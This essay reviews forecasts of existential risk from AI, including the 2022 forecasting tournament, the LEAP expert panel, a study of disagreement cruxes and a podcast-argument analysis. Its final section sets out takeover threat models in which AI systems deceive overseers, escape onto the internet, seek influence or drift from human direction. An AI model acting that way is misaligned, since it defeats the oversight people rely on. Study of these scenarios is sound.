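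The teams' written reasons discuss in some detail how AI might kill everyone. Participants who doubted the risk argued that doing so would be a huge logistical problem, that an AI system would gain little by hunting down the millions of people who live in remote places, and that the danger of putting AI in charge of critical systems was so obvious that nobody would do it. Those who took the risk more seriously listed biological weapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and argued that AI would end up running critical systems because it would be so much more efficient. They added that an AI system might need to succeed only once. The point about remote communities is a good argument against extinction but not against loss of control, since a world with a million people left, all of them powerless, would count as survival under the tournament's definition.

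The two groups were closer on what to do. Before and after the tournament, participants divided an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among the various threats. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they had to divide $50 billion from scratch, after the tournament. A superforecaster with an estimate of 0.38% could still think AI was the most neglected problem on the list. The groups agreed on where to send the next dollar or researcher, but they did not have to say whether a government should slow AI down, which would cost far more.

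It is unclear how literally to take such small percentages. The experiment with lightning odds that Grace and colleagues cite was part of this tournament. Members of the public first gave a median of 2% for AI extinction by 2100. After seeing the odds of various rare events, the same people gave 1 in 30 million. When the organisers removed the rarest events from the list, several people simply chose the lowest number remaining, perhaps as a way of saying "very unlikely". By 2024 nobody had tried this on the experts or superforecasters. They are more used to probabilities, so the effect is probably smaller for them, but even a much smaller effect could exceed an eightfold gap.

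### Four months of argument

The organisers had hoped that people who read each other's reasons would converge. On AI extinction by 2100, the experts' median fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger puts little weight on this movement, since news about AI safety during those months could have caused it. Dropouts also make the change harder to interpret. According to a comment under the institute's announcement, 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

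Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in the journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, that the stalemate would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence methodically, but makes more sense if they looked for confirmation of what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where nobody could soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones. The most worried also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

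That account is reasonable, but the format may also be partly to blame. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions, according to Astral Codex Ten. He met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and couldn't get sceptics to look closely at why recent progress might be more than hype. Another participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, complained of hastily written notes, waits of more than a week for feedback, and teammates who were mostly anonymous usernames. Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, found some excellent and others like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand".

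More time and a narrower subject don't seem to be enough to produce agreement, however. In a later Forecasting Research Institute project, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk concentrated on that subject alone and still barely converged.

### The accuracy check

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of these were about AI benchmarks, tests researchers use to measure progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the results with the probabilities participants gave in 2022.

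| What AI achieved | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. But the four questions weren't independent tests, because the same advance in language models contributed to all four results. Anyone who didn't foresee that advance was likely to get all four wrong.

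Experts expected more technological change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate. Climate experts expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

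Both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat two crude formulas, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it did no better than extending the trend.

Track records don't help in choosing between 3% and 0.38%, because the experts and superforecasters, as groups, have practically the same record. Individual records don't help either. When the institute sorted participants into four bands by short-range accuracy, the most accurate people were about as worried about the long run as the least accurate. The correlations between accuracy and long-range risk estimates were all close to zero.

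One reason is that the short-range questions could hardly have shown which camp was right about the long-term risk. Karger had noticed before the results came in that people who were very worried about AI and people who weren't gave similar forecasts for the next few years.

This evidence is limited, because participants' scores include their accuracy on topics such as hydrogen prices, which is probably a poor measure of judgement on AI, and because a sample this small could hide a modest correlation. A better test comes in 2030, when more questions resolve. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, which the experts gave a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. Even a yes would be evidence about timing, on which the two groups disagreed less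 than they did about extinction.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament's AI forecasts date from 2022, and the organisers asked participants for too much at once. In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people a few questions about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of leading AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison.

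Panellists often give a range instead of a single number, for example one value they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below and another they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. Ranges let researchers distinguish each expert's own uncertainty from disagreement between experts, which an ordinary survey mixes together. Suppose two experts forecast the share of American work hours that AI will assist in 2030. If both say "anywhere from 5% to 35%", they agree but are both very uncertain. If one is sure of 10% and the other is sure of 30%, each is confident but they disagree. The total variance of the pooled forecasts is the average variance within each person's forecast plus the variance between people's central estimates.

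In the first three waves of LEAP, 49% of the variation in forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between people. If every expert adopted the same central forecast, about half of the variation would remain, so a government that waited for experts to agree would still have to act under great uncertainty. These waves covered the progress and use of AI, and the split could be different for forecasts of catastrophes.

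Profession explains little of the disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers, few of them statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters also mostly agreed. As a group, the experts expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

LEAP lets its panel decide the outcome of questions that are hard to settle. In the first wave, panellists predicted what share of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress to describe the state of AI in 2030. The average expert's figure for "rapid" was 23%. Murphy and colleagues first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the institute later corrected the wording. The difference is important because someone can be almost certain that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" and equally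 certain that those panellists will be wrong.

### Dates for AGI

The eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a question about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as AI that is on sale, costs no more than five times as much as the human labour it could replace, and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The panel would again decide the outcome, and AGI would count as having arrived when more than half of the panellists agreed that it existed.

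The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047, whereas in the tournament they had expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did. The tournament used different definitions and different experts, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

The date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the two medians (0.8 × 0.5) gives a rough chance of 40% by 2050, reaching 50% only some years later. The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039, the date by which the median expert saw a one-in-four chance on the same condition. In his warning, Amodei assumes dangerous capabilities will arrive within a year, which most of the panel would think far too soon. But few panellists could rule it out on these numbers, and Amodei's swarm of agents would not have to meet the panel's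 demanding definition of AGI.

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can track how each person's forecasts change. In the first and eighth waves, participants were asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Some individual forecasts changed much more than these averages. Over the same nine months of news about AI, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

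### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, used conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume something else has happened. Panellists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, once assuming that AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and once assuming that it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The expert medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

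| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even if AI progresses rapidly, the median expert places nine-tenths of the century's risk after 2030. Many panellists evidently think a catastrophe could come decades after very powerful AI arrives, which would leave time to respond. People who issue public warnings often treat the two as nearly simultaneous.

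The slow and rapid figures for 2100 are close to the 2.13% and 12% that superforecasters and AI experts, respectively, gave for the same kind of catastrophe in 2022. The tournament's follow-up survey suggests that the two groups disagreed about more than the speed of AI progress, since their estimates of extinction risk still differed sixfold when everyone assumed AGI by 2070.

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen before a catastrophe, and this disagreement was as much about governments as about AI. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a tenth of humanity could die.

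Forecasters thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70%, so they do not doubt every danger. Both groups saw an even chance that such an event, if it happens at all, would happen by 2035. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems that use AI. Transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower. Most of these could happen while people remained fully in control of AI, so the rules that follow an early disaster might cover power grids and weapons but do little about misaligned agents.

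Experts and superforecasters also gave an even chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released both models.

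The tenth wave, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, covered benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 was 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress.

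Two people could accept all of the panel's median forecasts and still disagree about whether to slow AI down, as a crude calculation shows. Going from slow to rapid progress adds 8 percentage points to the chance that at least 800 million people die by 2100, which is 64 million expected deaths. If rapid progress also prevented 1.15 million deaths a year from the three diseases for fifty years, it would save about 58 million lives. This comparison leaves out longer lives for everyone else, which would favour speed, and the loss of all future generations in an extinction, which would favour slowing down.

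### The Millennium Prize forecast

One of LEAP's long-range forecasts has already been tested. It concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts between 18 August and 15 September 2025 on the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the problems. The median answer was 60% by 2040, but a quarter of the experts gave less than 30% and another quarter gave more than 81%.

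A proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI came about fourteen months later, in November 2026. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is one of the seven problems.

A single event can't show whether the panel's 60% was too low, but this one came earlier than the forecast suggested. If the chance had been spread evenly over the years to 2040, a 60% forecast would have implied only about 7% by November 2026. The panel probably expected less than that, because Bazir reports in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* that the experts gave just 20% for 2030, and the same calculation from that figure gives about 5%. In 2022, AI experts had given 8.6% to the Olympiad result, so this was the second time AI reached a milestone in mathematics years before most forecasters expected.

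On the Brier score, an expert who said 81% receives a penalty of 0.04 and one who said 30% receives 0.49. That is a good reason to prefer the first expert's next forecast about AI and mathematics but, given the tournament's results, not that expert's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. The proof matters more for the timelines. Panellists gave their median AGI date of 2050 six months before the proof appeared, and some may now want to choose an earlier date.

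## Studies that trace where opposing arguments part

The 2022 tournament measured how far apart experts and superforecasters were on AI, but it covered too many subjects to show which step in their reasoning divided them. Two later studies looked for that step. In one, worried and unworried people spent eight weeks searching for questions that would change each other's minds. The other used language models to break down arguments from hundreds of podcast interviews.

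### Eight weeks of argument

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The project ran in April and May 2023. A journal version of the paper appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the project, recommended or approved them.

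Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. As in the tournament, loss of control alone would not count.

The median estimate among concerned participants fell from 25% to 20%, while the median among sceptics rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, not to anything a sceptic had said. The groups also differed widely on disasters that would leave survivors. For an AI disaster that kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median estimate was 32% among the concerned and 1% among the sceptics.

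Critics of the tournament suspected that the two sides didn't understand each other. Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against this. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Moderators ran about 35 one-hour video calls in which participants had to summarise the opposing view. In a survey afterwards, each side described the other's case much as its supporters did. For example, concerned participants knew that sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and distrusted arguments without real-life examples.

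The sceptics did miss one argument, that survival would require many things to go right. A reader replying to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that this point came first in the concerned group's own list but was absent from the sceptics' version of it. The omission is serious because someone who thinks catastrophe needs a long chain of failures will start from a low probability of catastrophe, while someone who thinks survival needs a long chain of successes will start from a high one.

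### How to value a crux

The two groups might also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030. To test this, participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and everyone made quick forecasts on 33 of them. For each crux, participants estimated the chance that it would come true and the risk if it did. Those two numbers and a person's current estimate of the risk determine what their estimate must be if the crux does not come true.

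Suppose Maria puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 30% chance that a leading AI system will copy itself to outside servers by 2030, which would raise her estimate to 35%. Her current estimate has to equal the average of her two possible future estimates, weighted by their chances, because otherwise she would expect to change her mind in a particular direction. If no leading system copies itself by then, her estimate must therefore fall to (0.20 − 0.30 × 0.35) ÷ 0.70, or about 13.6%. She has a 30% chance of moving up by 15 points and a 70% chance of moving down by 6.4, so the expected size of the shift is 9 points. A crux like this one is valuable only if both outcomes are reasonably likely and the answer would move the estimate a long way.

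Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic scale instead of percentage points because they consider a change from 0.1% to 0.2% more significant than one from 15% to 18%. They calculate the value of a crux by taking a person's current uncertainty and subtracting the uncertainty the person can expect to have once the crux is settled. The uncertainty attached to a probability *p* is −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They then compare the result with the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Maria's crux is worth only about 5.6% of that, even though settling it would move her estimate noticeably in either direction.

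Most participants could find a question about that good, but seldom a much better one. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each person's most valuable crux had a median value of 5.3% of a perfect answer among the concerned and 9.5% among the sceptics. Low estimates also limit how much people can expect their views to change. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because a one-in-ten chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

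### Different questions for each side

The table lists cruxes that ranked highly for one group or the other. The values are medians, as a share of a perfect answer.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned) | Chance (sceptics) | Value (concerned) | Value (sceptics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
| Major powers declare war on each other and fight for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0% |
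| Experts chosen by the concerned group agree that someone has solved alignment in theory | 5% | 5% | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Evaluators find that leading AI models can replicate, acquire resources and avoid deactivation | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters give over 90% to a technology capable of causing human extinction existing by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0.45% |

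Each group's most valuable crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not have changed their estimates at all. "They seem to think very differently to me", one explained. The other cruxes differed because the groups were unsure about different things. Many sceptics doubted that anything could kill everyone, or that AI would seek power, so they wanted to see lethal technology or a demonstration. The concerned already expected dangerous abilities and were mainly unsure whether anyone could make such systems safe. A theoretical solution to alignment would have cut their median estimate from 25% to 2%, but would not have changed the sceptics' median.

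There was a small overlap. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the cruxes by raw value, which puts the evaluators' finding eighth for the sceptics. Measured as a share of the value of a perfect answer, it comes second, just behind superforecasters changing their minds. It was also the best crux for reducing disagreement in 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that settling this crux, whether evaluators find all three abilities in leading models, would close only about 5% of the gap for the median pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. If evaluators did find the abilities, the gap would widen, because the concerned participant would rise to 30.5% and the sceptic would barely move. If evaluators did not find them, the gap would narrow because the concerned participant would fall to 19.4%. The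 attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 bears on this crux.

Some popular policy questions had little value as cruxes. The median person in either group would not have changed their estimate if the US government required testing before companies deployed AI systems. An enforced international pause of at least six months would have lowered the concerned group's median to 9%, but the group gave such a pause only a 5% chance. Most participants took into account everything else they could infer about the world from the event, so the 9% does not reflect only how well they thought a pause would work. Governments that could agree on a pause would probably also take the danger seriously, and strict rules might pass only because AI had done something alarming.

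Developments before 2030 therefore explain little of the disagreement, at least when people consider them one at a time. Participants did not say how they would react to several surprises together, which might change their views much more. They spent ten minutes or less on most of the crux forecasts, and there were so few of them that many of the rankings could be due to chance.

### Agreement over a thousand years

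Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median probability was 88% among the concerned and 90% among the sceptics. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The median forecast was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. Sceptics expected that robots would lag behind software and that some important tasks would still need people. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned.

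At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a broader set of harms: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10. These could come from misuse or accidents as well as from misaligned AI.

| When AI causes one of these harms | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
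| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

(Each row is a separate median, so the first three don't add up to the last.) The totals of 40% and 30% are much closer than 20% and 0.12%, partly because an unhappy world and an empty one counted as the same result in the question. But the totals do show that the sceptics were worried about AI. One wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy, since both were "too damn high". The dates still make a practical difference, because someone who expects the danger after 2200 has time to build institutions slowly, unlike someone who expects AI to be in charge by 2045.

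For the period before 2100, the two groups disagreed most about AI that acts on its own goals. The concerned group's median probability that AI would intentionally cause extinction was 12%, compared with 0.02% among the sceptics. For extinction through human misuse of AI, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%. The sceptics accepted that an AI system could develop a goal that required killing everyone, but thought only a small share of possible goals would require it. The concerned group replied with instrumental convergence, the argument, also made by Hinton, that different goals can lead to the same subgoals.

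Rosenberg and colleagues also suspect a difference in worldview that goes beyond AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned started from the fate of other species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the institute's summary objected that giving weight to such arguments isn't a general worldview unless the concerned reason the same way about other subjects. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory, whereas a sceptic can point to the historical record. The project dealt only with AI, so it can't show whether the difference extends to other subjects.

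Rosenberg and colleagues recruited people who strongly disagreed, so the 20% and 0.12% do not represent the views of any wider group. The design is better suited to explaining a dispute than to measuring how common each view is.

### Five kinds of premise

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied arguments that people had already made in public. They used 491 of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026, which feature long interviews with scientists, technologists and others. Two language models independently broke each guest's views on AI into conclusions and premises, including unstated premises. A third model compared the two analyses and decided on the final version.

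The models sorted each premise into one of five types. A factual premise describes the present or past, and a forecast describes the future. A causal premise states that one thing causes or prevents another. A definitional premise defines a term, and an evaluative premise states that something is good or bad.

The models found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic argument by a different speaker, 9,182 pairs in all, and classified the conclusions as contradictory in 82% of them. They then searched those pairs for clashing premises and labelled a clash a root if it would remain after the speakers had settled all the others.

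One pair consists of Yann LeCun, who considers the risks overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who considers permanent control of superintelligence impossible. The models found seven clashes between them, of which three were roots:

- LeCun forecasts that superintelligence will emerge gradually, which leaves time to add safeguards. Yampolskiy forecasts systems that keep improving and eventually modify themselves.
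- LeCun makes the causal claim that good AI systems can be used against rogue ones. Yampolskiy answers that an existential failure allows no second chance.
- LeCun cites the historical fact that countermeasures follow every technological breakthrough. Yampolskiy denies that this record applies to failures nobody can recover from.

The other four disagreements all follow from the first, which is about how gradually AI will improve. If the two men agreed on that, the others should disappear too. One of the four is about whether better AI is automatically safer, as LeCun argues from the history of the turbojet. Neither man thinks extinction is acceptable, so on this reading their disagreement does not come from their values.

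The same pattern holds across the whole debate on existential risk, as the averages show.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Causal claims and forecasts make up about 39% of the premises but 66% of the root disagreements. If speakers were equally likely to disagree over any premise, the two columns would match. The share of root disagreements exceeds the share of premises by 11.5 percentage points for causal claims (95% interval 6.4 to 16.9) and by 15.0 for forecasts (11.1 to 19.0). Facts are the most common kind of premise but account for about half as many root disagreements as they would if the columns matched.

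Speakers often leave their values unstated, so a study of transcripts might miss moral disagreements. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method recovers unstated premises and that it did find clashes over values elsewhere, for instance in arguments about AI companions, where values account for about 30% of the roots of disagreement. That is reasonable, but two people who both think extinction unacceptable may still disagree about how much progress to give up to avoid it. Koçak and colleagues did not include regulation among the three debates they compared this way, although the models classed 157 conclusions as being about regulation and governance.

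The five types also leave out disagreement about what counts as evidence. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued on the podcast that warnings about AI are unfalsifiable, while the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described step by step how a system might escape. The models classified one root of their disagreement as factual and the other as causal, though Koçak and colleagues recognise that the dispute is partly about which claims are admissible. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had a similar complaint about theoretical arguments. Yet pessimistic arguments on the podcast were only slightly longer than optimistic ones, averaging 5.85 premises against 5.47 across all AI topics.

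The percentages are less precise than they look. In the LeCun comparison, Yampolskiy's point about second chances appears in two of the three roots, once in a causal dispute and once in a factual one. On existential risk, the first two models found the same clash 74% of the time and agreed on its exact location 60% of the time. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they did not check how disagreements were sorted into types. One host also chose all the guests. Still, the main result agrees with that of the adversarial collaboration, which used a different method and different people.

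### What the worried disagree about

Both studies compare worried people with unworried ones, so their main results don't explain why Amodei and Hinton, who are both worried, differ. The studies do contain some evidence about the worried people alone.

The concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration finished with estimates between 2.4% and 55%. They agreed about what some events would mean. All of them, for example, would have worried less after a theoretical solution to alignment, and more if an AI system wrote and released better AI software without being asked. But on the question most valuable to them, whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, they disagreed about what a yes would mean. Six thought such growth would make a catastrophe less likely, and five thought it would make one more likely. It could show that people had learned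 to control very powerful AI, or that very powerful AI had arrived and the danger was close. They also interpreted the evaluators' finding differently. One participant would have added 10 points to the risk because dangerous AI was coming sooner, while another would have been a little reassured that the tests were working.

Koçak and colleagues provide a larger sample. Their models grouped the pessimistic arguments about existential risk into 32 causal mechanisms. The most common is a misaligned superintelligence that pursues its own goals and eliminates humanity, which is close to Hinton's account. Twelve speakers describe this mechanism, in only 14 of the 115 chains of reasoning in the pessimistic catalogue. Thirteen of the 32 mechanisms appear in only one chain each.

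These counts exaggerate the variety, because many of the mechanisms overlap. The catalogue has separate entries for self-improving AI that escapes control (10 chains), an intelligence gap that makes AI uncontrollable (6), alien minds that people fail to understand (5) and a hostile uprising (4). Together with the first mechanism, these account for 39 chains, or about a third of the total. Some entries are hardly warnings about losing control, such as the complaint that talk of a superintelligent uprising distracts from present harms. The optimists' arguments are just as scattered, with 38 mechanisms and at most 10 chains for each, so the method may split arguments finely whatever people believe.

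Even with the broader grouping, about two-thirds of the chains describe something else. In 11 of them, technology in general advances faster than human wisdom. In seven, a few companies or states use AI to control everyone else, and in another seven, AI makes humans obsolete and replaces them. The guests were answering an interviewer's questions, not ranking causes, so a speaker who described one mechanism may well accept others. But in the 2021 survey, AI safety and governance researchers did estimate probabilities, and no scenario dominated there either.

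Some of these mechanisms would justify opposite policies. If the main danger is that a handful of organisations will monopolise powerful AI, that is a reason to spread the technology widely. One guest feared instead that companies would publish powerful models before anyone knew how to control them, which is a reason to limit who has them.

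## Theoretical accounts of how control could be lost

The language models reduced each podcast guest's argument to about six premises. Some researchers have described the same mechanisms at much greater length, which makes it easier to see what each one assumes, what people would notice first, and what evidence would count against it. Four of these accounts differ enough to treat separately: a misaligned system quickly takes over, firms and machines drift away from human direction, people lose influence as AI replaces them, and smaller harms accumulate until society breaks.

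### A quick takeover

The classic account comes from Bostrom. As Kasirzadeh (2024) explains in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, it combines instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. A very intelligent system could therefore have no goal that people would consider good. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone, because people might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material.

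Kasirzadeh also retells an example from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, in which an AI system seizes the Earth's resources to build supercomputers that can prove the Riemann hypothesis. Some goals would be more dangerous than others. In *Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey of such stories by Kenton, Shah and colleagues (2022), Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind says that a misaligned goal becomes dangerous if a system could always do significantly better at it with more resources. A system could always make more paperclips with more factories, but its search for a proof would end once it found one.

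Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply Bostrom's reasoning to current methods of building AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training gives a system preferences that are "practically impossible to predict" from what its programmers wanted. In their scenario, the system is at first too weak to resist correction, but later becomes capable enough to escape onto the internet, improve itself and invent new biotechnology. It then kills everyone as a side effect of pursuing its own ends. They argue that engineers can test their safety methods only while the system is weak, but the methods have to work on the first try once it is strong.

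This mechanism assumes that the system's goals will conflict with human survival, and that there won't be a long period in which AI systems are strong enough to reveal bad goals but too weak to achieve them. The first sign would probably be systems that deceive their overseers or acquire access nobody gave them. But a capable system would have a reason to hide such behaviour, so years of good conduct would reassure a sceptic much more than Yudkowsky.

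Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, dispute both assumptions. (They run an AI company, Mechanize, and write that their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world.) Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which produced human tastes that nobody could have predicted. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution acts only through genes, while training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly, so it is more like raising a child. A child who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. They also expect a long period in which AI systems are in a position similar to Microsoft's, too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but unable to take over the world. During that period, they argue, people can observe failures and correct them, as OpenAI did with successive versions of its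 models.

A long middle period would make a quick takeover much less likely if the failures in it resembled the later, more dangerous ones. It would help much less if AI systems misbehaved only when they expected to win. Yudkowsky and Soares have this possibility in mind when they compare AI to captive dragons that roast their owners once fully grown, no matter how slowly they grew.

### Firms and machines that drift

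Paul Christiano, who invented reinforcement learning from human feedback (training AI on people's ratings of its answers), expects a less dramatic failure. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he observes that AI is best at goals that are easy to measure. A police force can measure reported crime more easily than crime itself, and an AI system told to reduce the reports might eventually do so by suppressing complaints and hiding the force's failures. Companies would have the same problem if their AI pursued profits, and legislators if theirs pursued the appearance of solving problems. People would notice at first and choose better measures, but society would become too complex for them to keep up, and they would have to hand that job to AI as well. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, because people would be getting richer for a while.

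Christiano then adds systems that seek influence. Training favors systems that perform well, and a system that sought influence would perform well because pleasing its overseers is a good way to gain it. Such systems would do useful work until so much depended on them that society could not recover if many failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off a cascade of failures. This ends much like a quick takeover, but it involves many systems that people already depend on.

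Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes a similar scenario involving companies. Software that does the work of managers spreads through every industry because firms without it fall behind. The most automated firms trade with each other, replace their remaining staff, and become too fast and complicated for regulators or their own boards to follow. Their goods are so cheap that nobody can prove harm in court. By the time people realise the danger, they rely on these firms for basic needs. The firms gradually use up or destroy the farmland, water or oxygen that people need and machines do not.

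Critch retells the story with software replacing engineers before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves to keep up, and the ending is the same each time. Competition drives the process no matter which firm takes each step. Critch compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, where the group keeps going even if one member wanders off. Shutting down or aligning a single company's AI would therefore not be enough to stop the process.

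Both writers assume that anyone who slows down will lose out to competitors, and that people become dependent on AI before they understand the problem. An early sign would be a measure that keeps improving while what it is supposed to track does not. Later, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear. Christiano warns that a society good at fixing small failures may have no medium-sized ones to alert it to the danger.

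A country that slowed automation and still prospered would be evidence against this mechanism. One objection in principle is that if every AI system did what its owner wanted, an automated company would still spend its profits as its shareholders wished. Kenton and colleagues report that readers of Critch's post argued along these lines that solving alignment for individual systems would remove the threat to human existence. Critch replied that the central problem was a failure to cooperate on alignment, so both problems needed solving. The objection is strong against the claim that humanity would die out, but weaker against the claim that it would lose control, because shareholders can't direct a company they no longer understand.

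### Losing influence to AI

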